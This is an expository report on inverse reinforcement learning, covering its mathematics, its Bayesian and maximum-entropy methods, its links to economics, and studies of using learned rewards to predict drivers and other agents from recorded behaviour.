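# Inferring the preferences of other agents from their behaviour: learned rewards, value learning and the limits of observation

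## How a machine infers a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it does. The agent may be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot, an animal or another machine. A second system searches for preferences that would make sense of the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program is given a numerical score for outcomes and learns by trial and error how to act to get a high score. IRL reverses this by inferring the score from the actions.

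Engineers want a method for inferring rewards from behaviour for machines that share a road or a workspace with others. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute its appeal to the prospect of autonomous agents that can model others "without intervening in the performance of the task". Researchers in AI safety have proposed it for the much larger task of teaching machines what people value. Both proposals rely on the same inference. In this report, the observer is the system that does the inferring, and the observed agent is the one whose behaviour it studies. Some papers call the observer the learner or the robot, and the observed agent the expert or the demonstrator.

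Inferring the score is useful when a programmer would struggle to write it down. For chess, a programmer can simply write 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts this with cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, two chores that Paul Christiano and colleagues used as examples in 2017, where it is quite unclear what to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a written score would have to give each of these an exact weight. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could name the weights, and showing someone how to drive is much easier than naming them.

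### The problem that IRL inverts

Most work in the field models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. There is a set S of states the agent can be in and a set A of actions it can take. A transition function T gives the probability T(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R gives each state and action a number R(s,a), with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives rewards less weight the further in the future they are. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached the present state.

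*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the roads around Pittsburgh as an MDP of this kind. Each of its more than 300,000 states is a stretch of road, and each of its 900,000 actions is a move from one stretch to the next at an intersection. The rewards are negative until the driver reaches the destination, because driving takes time, uses fuel and is stressful. Each action in this model has a certain outcome, but in other MDPs the outcome is random. Abbeel and Ng, for example, tested their method on a grid where a move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction.

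A trajectory is the record of one run through an MDP, a list of states and actions in order: (s₀,a₀), (s₁,a₁), (s₂,a₂) and so on. Its worth to the agent is the discounted sum

R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts for 8.1. A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

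One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

where the sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over the actions available there. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation. Q is what makes the inference hard, and also what makes it interesting. A driver who turns on to a slow ramp in order to reach a fast motorway has shown no fondness for ramps. To read a preference off a single action, the observer has to know where the action leads and what the agent could do once there.

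Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function. In the inverse problem, as Arora and Doshi define it, the observer has a Markov decision process with its reward function missing, plus either the observed agent's policy or a set of its trajectories, and must find the reward function that best explains that behaviour. Their definition assumes that the observer sees every trajectory perfectly. The classical version also gives the observer the full list of states and actions and the exact transition probabilities, so only the reward function is unknown. Even with this much prior knowledge, it is unclear what "best explains" should mean, and much of the field's early work tried to settle that question.

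### The first answers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where the rewards are hard for a scientist to specify from outside.

Andrew Ng and Russell followed in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which characterises the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. For a finite MDP in which rewards depend only on the state, the test is short enough to write out, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer from 2018, does so. Label the actions so that the agent takes action 1 in every state. Then its policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

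(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every entry.

Here P₁ and Pₐ are tables of transition probabilities for the two actions, I is the identity matrix, and R is a list of rewards, one for each state. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that follows its policy. For each state, the whole expression compares the expected value of the next state under action 1 with that under action a. The policy passes if no other action gives a higher expected value in any state.

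The requirement that the observed behaviour be optimal gives linear inequalities in the reward R, which standard software solves quickly, but they have too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added two tie-breakers. Among the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, they preferred those under which the agent's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and those that are small, with zero in most states. These are sensible heuristics, but they aren't evidence about the agent, so the reward function with the widest margin may not be the one the agent has.

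Abbeel and Ng, in 2004, found a way to get useful results without settling the matter. They supposed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a state, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and w holds the unknown weights. Every policy then has a list of feature expectations, μ(π), the discounted amount of each feature that it accumulates on average. The value of the policy is just w·μ(π). Now suppose the observer finds some policy π′ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the observed agent's, μ(E). If w has length at most 1, then

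|w·μ(π′) − w·μ(E)| ≤ ε

and this holds for any such w, including the true one that nobody knows. Their algorithm looks for such a policy in rounds. It finds the weights under which the observed agent outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and stops when the margin falls below ε. They proved that the number of rounds grows only a little faster than the number of features.

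The resulting apprentice performs about as well as its teacher, measured by the teacher's own reward function, but it may not have learned what that function is. Abbeel and Ng wrote that the algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". This matters a good deal to anyone who wants the reward function itself, though it hardly matters for flying a helicopter in the conditions of the demonstration.

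### Choices as noisy evidence

Real drivers do not always take the best route. If an observer assumes that they do, a single missed turn means the true reward function cannot explain the recorded route. Ziebart and colleagues criticised margin methods for this problem, since they perform poorly when no single reward makes the recorded behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

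What the observer needs is a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function produces actions, mistakes included. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, also known as the softmax or logit rule:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

with the sum over all actions available in s. More briefly, P(a|s) is proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). The parameter β says how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes ever closer to always taking the best one. Only differences in Q count. With β = 1 and two options, an agent takes the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1 unit, 88% if by 2 and 95% if by 3. Slips that cost little are thus common and expensive ones rare, which is roughly what one would hope for in a model of a competent person, although people also depart from it in systematic ways.

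With a model of this kind, an observer can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about a person's preferences after each action. For example, the observer might consider only two hypotheses, that the person prefers A to B by 1 unit or that they prefer B to A by 1 unit. It starts with even odds and assumes β = 1. If the person picks A, the probability of that choice was e/(e + 1), or 0.73, under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second. The ratio of the two is e, so the odds rise to about 2.7:1 and the observer's confidence in the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 73%. Each further choice of A multiplies the odds by e again, so after three the odds are about 20:1, or 95%. A choice of B divides the odds by e, so two choices of A and one of B give the same odds as a single choice of A.

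These figures depend heavily on β. If the observer had assumed β = 0.1, meaning that the person's preferences have almost no effect on their choices, one choice of A would have raised its confidence from 50% to 52.5%, and three would have raised it to 57%. With β = 5, a single choice would have raised it above 99%. The observer can't easily learn β from the same data, because β and the size of the rewards only appear multiplied together. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Many papers set β to 1, so the size of the inferred rewards also reflects how consistently the person chooses.

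With two hypotheses, the calculation can be done by hand. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir extended it to whole spaces of reward functions in 2007 and called the method Bayesian IRL. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) generalised it. In that paper, the observer starts with a prior probability for every reward function and a separate prior for the reliability parameter, η. The posterior probability of a reward function is then proportional to its prior times the probability of each recorded action, averaged over the possible values of η. The probabilities of the resulting transitions drop out of this calculation because, once the agent has acted, the next state doesn't depend on what the agent wanted. There are too many reward functions to list, so the program samples them. It proposes a reward function and an η, solves the MDP to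 get Q, calculates the probability of the recorded actions, and keeps or discards the proposal by comparing that probability with the previous one. After many rounds, it has a collection of reward functions in which the plausible ones appear often.

Giving a range of candidate rewards, rather than a single best one, shows how much the evidence leaves open. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also reported that they could accurately infer the preferences of an agent that acted poorly on them, then compute a policy that served those preferences better than the agent had. Copying the agent could never produce that improvement. The method works if the agent's mistakes have the form the model assumes. It needs a lot of computation, because it has to solve the MDP again for every candidate it proposes.

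### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Most later work builds on a method that Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. They kept Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching features, but many ways of behaving match the same features, so the observer needs a rule for choosing which to assume. They used a principle from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, which is to choose, from all the probability distributions that agree with the data, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. Any other distribution would favour some paths over others without support from the data.

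When actions have certain outcomes, this principle leads to a definite formula. The probability of a path is

P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where f lists the path's total feature counts, θ holds the reward weights, and Z is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the Boltzmann rule again, with β = 1, applied to whole paths instead of single actions. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e.

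The natural way to find θ is to maximise the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to what the agent did. The gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the recorded paths, is the average feature counts in the data minus the expected feature counts under the model. We can therefore find θ by gradient ascent.

1. Guess the weights θ.
2. Compute the behaviour that those weights imply, and its expected feature counts.
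3. Subtract these from the feature counts in the data.
4. Move θ a little in the direction of the difference, and go back to step 2 until the difference vanishes.

A commuter has two routes to work. Route A takes 20 minutes and has one toll, while route B takes 30 minutes and has none. Over ten days, the commuter takes A on eight days and B on two. If the features are travel time in tens of minutes and number of tolls, the feature counts are (2, 1) for A and (3, 0) for B. The commuter's daily average is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 tens of minutes and 0.8 tolls.

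Start with both weights at zero. The model then sees no difference between the routes and gives each 50%, which implies 2.5 tens of minutes and 0.5 tolls. The gradient is (2.2 − 2.5, 0.8 − 0.5), or (−0.3, +0.3). The real commuter spends less time on the road than the model expects and pays more tolls, so the weight on time should fall and the weight on tolls should rise. With a step size of 1, the fit goes like this:

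| Round | Weight on time | Weight on tolls | Predicted share of route A | Remaining difference (time, tolls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | (−0.30, +0.30) |
| 1 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 65% | (−0.15, +0.15) |
| 2 | −0.45 | +0.45 | 71% | (−0.09, +0.09) |
| 3 | −0.54 | +0.54 | 75% | (−0.05, +0.05) |
| End | −0.69 | +0.69 | 80% | (0, 0) |

For the commuter to take A four times as often as B, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by ln 4, about 1.39. The fitted rewards are −0.69 for A and −2.08 for B, a difference of 1.39, so the model exactly reproduces the choice of A on eight days in ten. The fitted weights also imply that the commuter likes paying tolls, but other weights without that oddity would have fitted the ten days just as well.

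In this small case the feature counts alone determine the answer, so maximum entropy isn't needed. If there were instead two toll-free roads of 30 minutes each, and the observer knew only the averages, the data would fix their combined share at 20% but not the split between them. Maximum entropy gives each road 10%.

A city has too many paths to list, since their number grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing them by making two sweeps over the road map. The backward sweep starts at the destination and, for each stretch of road, sums the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue. The probability of taking a turn is the share of that sum that comes from paths beginning with that turn. The forward sweep starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to calculate, step by step, how often a driver is expected to cross each stretch. Multiplying these counts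 by the features of each stretch and adding the results gives the expected feature counts used in step 2.

They tested the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. After cleaning the data, they used a fifth of the trips to fit weights for 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their origins and destinations. On average, the predicted route matched the real one for 78.8% of the distance, and it matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips. Rawat and Rust describe the 78.8% as the share of paths predicted correctly, which overstates the result. A model that always predicts the fastest route scored 72.4% and 43% on the same measures. The learned preferences therefore improved the predictions, but much of the accuracy came from having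 the driver's destination and from the fact that cab drivers are in a hurry.

The closest rival in that test was the Boltzmann rule applied turn by turn, with 77.3% of the distance. The two differ in a way that is easy to miss. Imagine three equally good routes from home to work, where one leaves by the front gate and the other two share the back gate and fork later. Applied at each decision, the Boltzmann rule sees two gates of equal value and gives each 50%, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The path formula gives each a third. One can get the same thirds from the turn-by-turn rule by changing how it values a state. In place of the best continuation, max Q, use the "soft" value

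V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

A fork with two equally good branches is then worth log 2 more than a single road, so the commuter takes the back gate twice as often as the front. Whether real people behave as if having options were valuable in itself is an empirical question.

When the environment is partly random, the 2008 formula produces a model that favours risk. Rawat and Rust explain that this happens because the entropy of whole paths includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. In 2010, Brian Ziebart and colleagues fixed the problem with "causal" entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices. Later researchers used neural networks to extend this version, which has the soft value built in. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where a team fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality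 of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

### Copying actions and asking for comparisons

If the aim is a machine that behaves like the agent, behavioural cloning is a more direct method. This form of imitation learning uses recorded pairs of state and action to train a model to predict the action from the state. It requires no MDP and no assumption that the agent was trying to achieve anything.

Copying behaviour works less well when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that a car cannot follow an expert's recorded path down a motorway, because the traffic is different each time. A copied policy can react to the traffic, but only in the ways its examples cover. Suppose the commuter's city opens a third road that takes 25 minutes and has no toll. The rule "A on eight days in ten" gives no prediction for the new road, but the fitted weights predict 62% for A, 22% for the new road and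 16% for B. Arora and Doshi note that a small change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless while the reward function stays as valid as before. Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 experiment that supports this, in which Justin Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot in two ways, then disabled two of its legs. The version that had learned to match the expert's behaviour failed completely, while the one with a separately learned reward function used it to develop a new, crawling gait. Predictions from an inferred reward are only as accurate as that reward, however, and the commuter's supposed taste for tolls is a reason to be careful with the 62%.

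Another way to get a reward function is to ask people which of two outputs they prefer. Chatbot developers rely on this method. A rater picks one of two answers to the same question, and a model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula is the Boltzmann rule with two options, which gives the probability of choosing x over y as exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y))), so the statistics are close to those of the A-or-B example above. The evidence is different, because the rater answers a question asked in order to train a machine, whereas the commuter is only trying to get to work. The rater also judges a finished product, so the machine can learn from the answer without working out what the rater was planning. And people can judge much that they cannot do. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated body that runs. Anybody can see whether it runs properly, but almost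 nobody could specify the sequence of controls that makes it do so. IRL cannot be used there, since it needs someone who can at least roughly perform the task.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had developed much of this independently and earlier. In 1987 John Rust published a study of Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* describe the choice Zurcher made each month for each bus, which was either to keep the engine and do routine maintenance or to pay a large one-off cost to replace it. Rust asked what costs Zurcher must have had in mind to replace engines when he did. The bus's condition is the state, keeping or replacing the engine is the action, and the task is to recover the reward function. Economists call this dynamic discrete choice.

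Rust's model explains irregular behaviour without assuming that the agent makes mistakes. The reward for each action is r(s,a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a private consideration that changes from month to month and that only the agent sees, such as a mechanic being off sick or a spare engine being in stock. The agent always picks the action with the highest total, but its choices look random to an observer who cannot see ε. If ε follows a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a long right tail, the choice probabilities take exactly the softmax form, and the spread of ε corresponds to 1/β. Machine-learning researchers get the same formula from a different assumption, that the agent earns a bonus for keeping its policy random.

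Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the scales match, the two models yield the same Q, policy and distribution over trajectories for the same rewards and discount factor. No amount of recorded behaviour can therefore distinguish them. The commuter may have had an errand on the way on the two days they took the slow road, or their choices may just vary. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, find the second explanation odd, since it is not clear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. They do mention a possible justification for a single choice, which Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay gave in 2015. Finding out which option is best takes effort, and a person who tries to save that effort will choose by the softmax formula.

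IRL researchers mostly want a reward function with which to train a machine, while economists want to know how people would respond to something that has never happened. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has varied so little that economists cannot tell from past data what a cut would do. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax and used those preferences to simulate the effects of other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

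## Modelling other agents without disturbing the task

Arora and Doshi suggest that agents could model others without intervening in the task, but this depends on data recorded in that task. Their example is a self-driving car, B, joining a congested motorway from a slip road. A human-driven car, A, is approaching in the lane B has to join, and B must reach the end of the slip road either before or after A. A's driver may brake, ease off or speed up a little. Given the driver's preferences, B could work out which of these is likely and choose its gap accordingly.

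The data would come from recordings of ordinary traffic such as NGSIM, which contains real trajectories of cars in both positions. Arora and Doshi propose to learn from earlier cars that were in B's position and merged, although B has to predict the driver in A. The example conflates two uses of IRL that their survey lists separately: learning a task from people who do it well and predicting what somebody else will do. Only prediction is relevant when one agent models another.

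The phrase about not intervening can also be read in two ways. It could mean that watching does not interrupt the observed agent. For example, nobody has to stop A's driver to ask how close they like other cars to come, or swerve at them to find out. It could also mean that modelling A does not make B any worse at its own task of merging. The wording fits the first reading better, and as a remark about recorded data it is hard to dispute. An engineer building car B will care more about the second, for which Arora and Doshi give no measurement. They recommend inverse learning error, which compares how much the observed agent's policy and the policy that is optimal for the learned reward would each earn under the agent's true reward. It therefore measures how well B would drive in A's place. The error can be zero even when the two policies differ, if both are optimal, so B could have zero error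 and still expect A to brake when A accelerates.

For the claim to be of use to B, four things have to be true:

1. Recorded behaviour is enough, so nobody has to experiment on the observed agent.
2. When conditions change, a learned reward function predicts the agent better than a copy of its policy does.
3. The observer can afford the data and the computation.
4. The observed agent does not react to the observer.

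If a copy predicted just as well, B could still watch and predict, but it would have no reason to use IRL for it.

### Whether a recording is enough

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) is the largest test of what an observer can learn from recordings alone. The team fitted a reward function to some of the trips that people had made over two weeks with the app's navigation switched on, then predicted the routes of the other trips from their origins and destinations. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. For cars worldwide, predicting the fastest route was correct 38.9% of the time. Adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and choosing the route with the highest learned reward raised it to 49.6%. The 16% improvement reported in the paper is relative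 to the hand-tuned figure, a gain of about seven percentage points. For mopeds and scooters, which the team could test only in nine metropolitan areas, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

These results required no experiments on drivers, which is good evidence that recordings are enough to predict more behaviour of the same kind. But people who have navigation switched on also see a suggested route, so the data partly show how far they follow Google's advice. Barnes and colleagues also concede that, even after they filtered out poor trips, their system will have learned some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want.

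Predicting behaviour under new conditions is harder, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) has a theorem about how much harder. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances in which the agent makes them, and the resulting utility, which an IRL observer never sees. The theorem assumes that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its own world model, and that this model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches. The rest of the agent's world model stays hidden.

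Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In the records, treatment 1 gives a good outcome for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the system prescribes treatment 1. A hospital wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that both fit every figure in the records. In the first, treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. A system with the second model would switch to treatment 0, but an observer could not learn which model the system has by watching it in the original hospital, however long they watched.

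The arithmetic behind this is simple. Only 40% of the original patients had healthy blood pressure on their own. With treatment 1 all of them did well, and with treatment 0 half of them did, which is 20% of all patients. The remaining 60% never had healthy blood pressure, so the records leave open how they would have fared with it. Perhaps all of them would have done well, or none. Treatment 1 might therefore succeed for anything from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 for anything from 20% to 80%. In a simple case like this one, the theorem says that an observer can rule out a decision d* exactly when the worst case for some other decision d is better than the best case for d*:

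P_d(good, z) > P_d*(good, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

Here z is the new condition, P_d*(z) is how often it already held in the records under decision d*, and P_d(good, z) is how often it held together with a good outcome under decision d. The observer can't rule out treatment 0, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. If 95% of the original patients had had healthy blood pressure, a recorded advantage of just over five percentage points would have been enough to rule it out.

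B can learn a good deal from recordings of a motorway about conditions that already occur there occasionally. If the authorities introduce a much lower speed limit, old recordings constrain B's predictions only to the extent that some traffic was already moving at that speed. An experiment with the new limit would show how traffic behaves under it, but would require someone to intervene.

Recordings can also leave motives unclear when the people in them care about one another. Suppose car A slows down as car B comes along the slip road. A's driver may dislike having other cars close by, or may be letting B in. Both motives exist on real roads, and *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that a courtesy term helps explain the trajectories in the NGSIM driving data. The motive matters to B because a driver who only fears a collision may not make room while B is still at a comfortable distance.

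Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked out when an observer can tell such motives apart. They suppose that each of n agents maximises

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is what agent i wants for itself, the sum covers what the others want for themselves, and λᵢ is the agent's level of altruism. An egoist has λ = 0. At λ = 1 an agent cares as much about the others' average welfare as about its own, and at λ = −1 it is as keen to harm them. An observer who watches a single group cannot in general recover the rᵢ, even if someone tells it every λ. It can if it sees each agent in two groups, provided that the groups behave differently enough. In that case it can determine every λ exactly, and each rᵢ up to an added constant.

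They tested this on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. With the same total number of recordings, their best method had an error in λ of 0.024 when the recordings came from four different line-ups of players and 0.352 when they all came from one, on a scale where a random guess has an error of 1. Recordings from a single line-up can sometimes work in practice, since another of their methods did almost as well with one line-up (0.059) as with four (0.040) in this test, though it did poorly in four-player games.

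A second experiment showed that a misreading can do harm. Three simulated chefs, all mildly hostile to one another, worked in pairs in a small kitchen. From recordings of them, Villin and Dimitrakakis built artificial partners with chosen levels of altruism. They then compared how well a chef did with each of these partners and with a partner that knew everybody's true rewards. The average error was 0.025 when the recordings covered all three pairs and 0.330 when they covered only one. With an existing method that did not separate the two motives, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the chef and sometimes harmed it.

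An observer can see an agent in different groups without intervening if the groups change on their own. On a motorway, the cars around a driver keep changing, but the observer must be able to recognise the driver again. In a workplace with fixed crews, someone would have to change the crews.

### A learned reward against a copy

The usual argument for learning rewards is that they remain valid when the surroundings change, whereas a copied policy may not. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, using a simulated merge much like car B's. A robot car drives in the middle of three lanes, with a human driver behind it and two lorries ahead blocking the middle and right lanes. The robot does best if it pulls into the left lane in front of the human, who will then make room. Waiting for the human to pass is safe but slow.

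One version of the robot modelled the human as maximising a weighted sum of things such as progress, distance from other cars and staying in lane, and used IRL to estimate the weights. Another used a neural network to predict the human's movements directly. Both started with recordings of the human driving alone.

The reward-based robot tried to merge into the gap from the start. It had no recording of the human responding to another car, but its model included a term for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the human would make room. The network had learned from a driver with nothing to respond to, so its predictions hardly changed with the robot's plans, and the robot using it waited. Recordings of the human near a car at constant speed didn't help, because the human barely had to respond in those either. Letting the robot collect its own data also didn't help, because it always waited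 and so never recorded the human yielding. The network performed as well as the reward-based model only when the researchers gave it examples of the ideal merge, and it needed about ten times as much data.

That is a large advantage, but much of it came from the researchers' assumptions. They had chosen the right list of things for a driver to care about, and the simulated human had so far behaved exactly as the reward-based robot assumed. They then altered the human in eight ways. One version had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, another stopped in panic when a car got close behind, and the most awkward one tried to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based robot still did better at first, and the network later matched it in most cases but never surpassed it. When Swamy and colleagues trained both on the original human and tested them on the altered ones, the reward-based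 version again tended to do better.

Some of this success is weak evidence for the theory, because it came from two faults that cancelled out. With the aggressive human, the learned reward wrongly predicted that the human would slow down. This led the robot to merge early, a move whose long-run benefit its planner would otherwise have missed because it looked only a few steps ahead. Swamy and colleagues say that the two faults might compound each other in another environment, and they expect a direct model with enough of the right data to do better on average. The result also shows that a robot can drive well despite predicting badly, so the quality of an observer's model may not be a reliable measure of its performance.

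Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, recorded simulated cars on a roundabout, trained models on 80% of the recordings and predicted the cars' actions in the rest. When conditions stayed the same and the models had only the recordings to learn from, a copy of the policy and their inverse reinforcement learning method each got a little over 80% of the actions right. The method's accuracy rose to about 95% when the observer also drove around the roundabout and used that experience to improve its picture of what matters there. The inferred rewards were a better basis for a new driver than the copied policy. Agents trained on those rewards obtained 92% of the best achievable score, against 81% for the copy. In a video game about collecting fruit, the figures were 35% and 37%, so the advantage is not universal.

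On real roads, rewards have a practical advantage over copied policies when the destination changes. A copied policy needs a separate rule for each pair of location and destination, while a reward function needs only a number for each turn, which a route planner can combine with any destination. With 200 million stretches of road, only the reward function is feasible. Yet when Barnes and colleagues used the rewards from one region to predict routes in another, accuracy fell. They interpreted this as a sign of local preferences. Some of the drop may instead come from errors in the map, because their best model has an adjustable reward for every stretch of road, and such rewards can compensate for those errors. In Nottingham, the map marked a good route as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used it anyway, and the model learned a large bonus for that stretch. The bonus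 improves predictions as long as the map is wrong. If someone corrected the map but left the bonus in place, the model would send too many drivers that way.

The data alone can't show that a reward of this kind is spurious. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and plan their days, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out that someone who avoids a toll road may be short of money, have to drop a child at school by a deadline, have no suitable vehicle or not know about the road. The apparent avoidance may also come from a gap in the GPS record or congestion caused by other drivers. A flexible reward function can fit the behaviour under any of these six explanations, but they predict different responses to a higher toll. Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and judged that evidence on real interventions, and on transfer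 from one road network to another, was still limited.

Models that only summarise behaviour can also predict the effect of a new policy if policies have varied enough in the past, as Rawat and Rust note. Learned rewards should therefore show their advantage in changes without close precedent. But by Bellot and colleagues' theorem, those are also the changes for which recordings least constrain predictions of the agent's behaviour. Swamy and colleagues' robot got round this limit because its designers already knew that people avoid collisions, which the robot did not learn by watching.

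### Data and computation

The main computational burden in IRL is solving the observed agent's decision problem again for each candidate reward. Rawat and Rust report that, with |S| states and |A| actions, one sweep of the standard method takes on the order of |A| × |S|² operations, and a solution takes many sweeps. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the situation. Swamy and colleagues describe each car by four numbers (two position coordinates, a speed and a heading), so two cars need eight. If each number can take ten values, there are 100 million states for two cars and a trillion for three. Road maps need less computation because each stretch of road leads to only a few others. Researchers can also replace the grid of states with an approximation, as Swamy and colleagues did by modelling the human as planning a few steps ahead in continuous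 space.

Barnes and colleagues needed 1.4 years of computing time on graphics processors, spread over a large cluster, even after reducing the computation in several ways. They divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward function for each. They merged stretches of road that offer no choice of turn, which together with another simplification of the map made training 2.7 times as fast. They also assumed that a traveller weighs up all possible routes for the next ten steps and takes the best route from there, rather than weighing up all possible routes to the destination. This made training 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may really plan this way.

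All of that computation happens before anyone asks for directions. The rewards are stored in a database, and an ordinary route search can then use them to find a route in an instant. Car B could have its rewards prepared in the same way, but at the end of the slip road it has to predict how A will respond to each of its possible moves, while A's driver is making similar predictions about B. This is a game, and Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, consider such games too demanding to solve in real time. They instead solve a coarser game over a longer period and use its results to guide detailed planning of the next few moments.

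Even small problems can require a lot of computation when there are several agents. Villin and Dimitrakakis left two of their own methods out of the kitchen experiment, which has 3,420 states and two chefs at a time, because they would have taken too long to run. The method that Filos and colleagues propose learns a separate component for each observed agent, so its computational demands grow in proportion to the number of agents. That is manageable for a roundabout with a handful of cars but harder on a motorway, where a new driver appears every few seconds.

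Inverse reinforcement learning is practical for an observer when the problem has a simple structure, such as a road map, and the observer can learn about it in advance from many recordings. The more its designers already know about what the observed agents care about, the less data the observer needs.

### When the observed agent reacts

A camera on a bridge can record motorway traffic for years without changing it, but a car driving in that traffic can't observe it without affecting it. The two cases are easy to confuse because the same recordings may be used in both.

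In some tasks the observer can keep the observed agent from reacting. Arora and Doshi cite a study by Bogert and Doshi in which a robot learns the preferences and route of patrollers to get past them. As long as the patrollers haven't noticed the robot, predictions from recordings of their normal rounds should hold. If they notice it, those predictions become useless when the robot most needs them.

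*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) used IRL to infer a reward function for human drivers. An autonomous car then predicted how a driver would respond to each of its possible moves and chose the move with the most useful response. The car pulled in front of people to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction so that the other driver would go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without the researchers programming them. A user study suggested that real people responded as intended. A later summary, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the driving as more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer.

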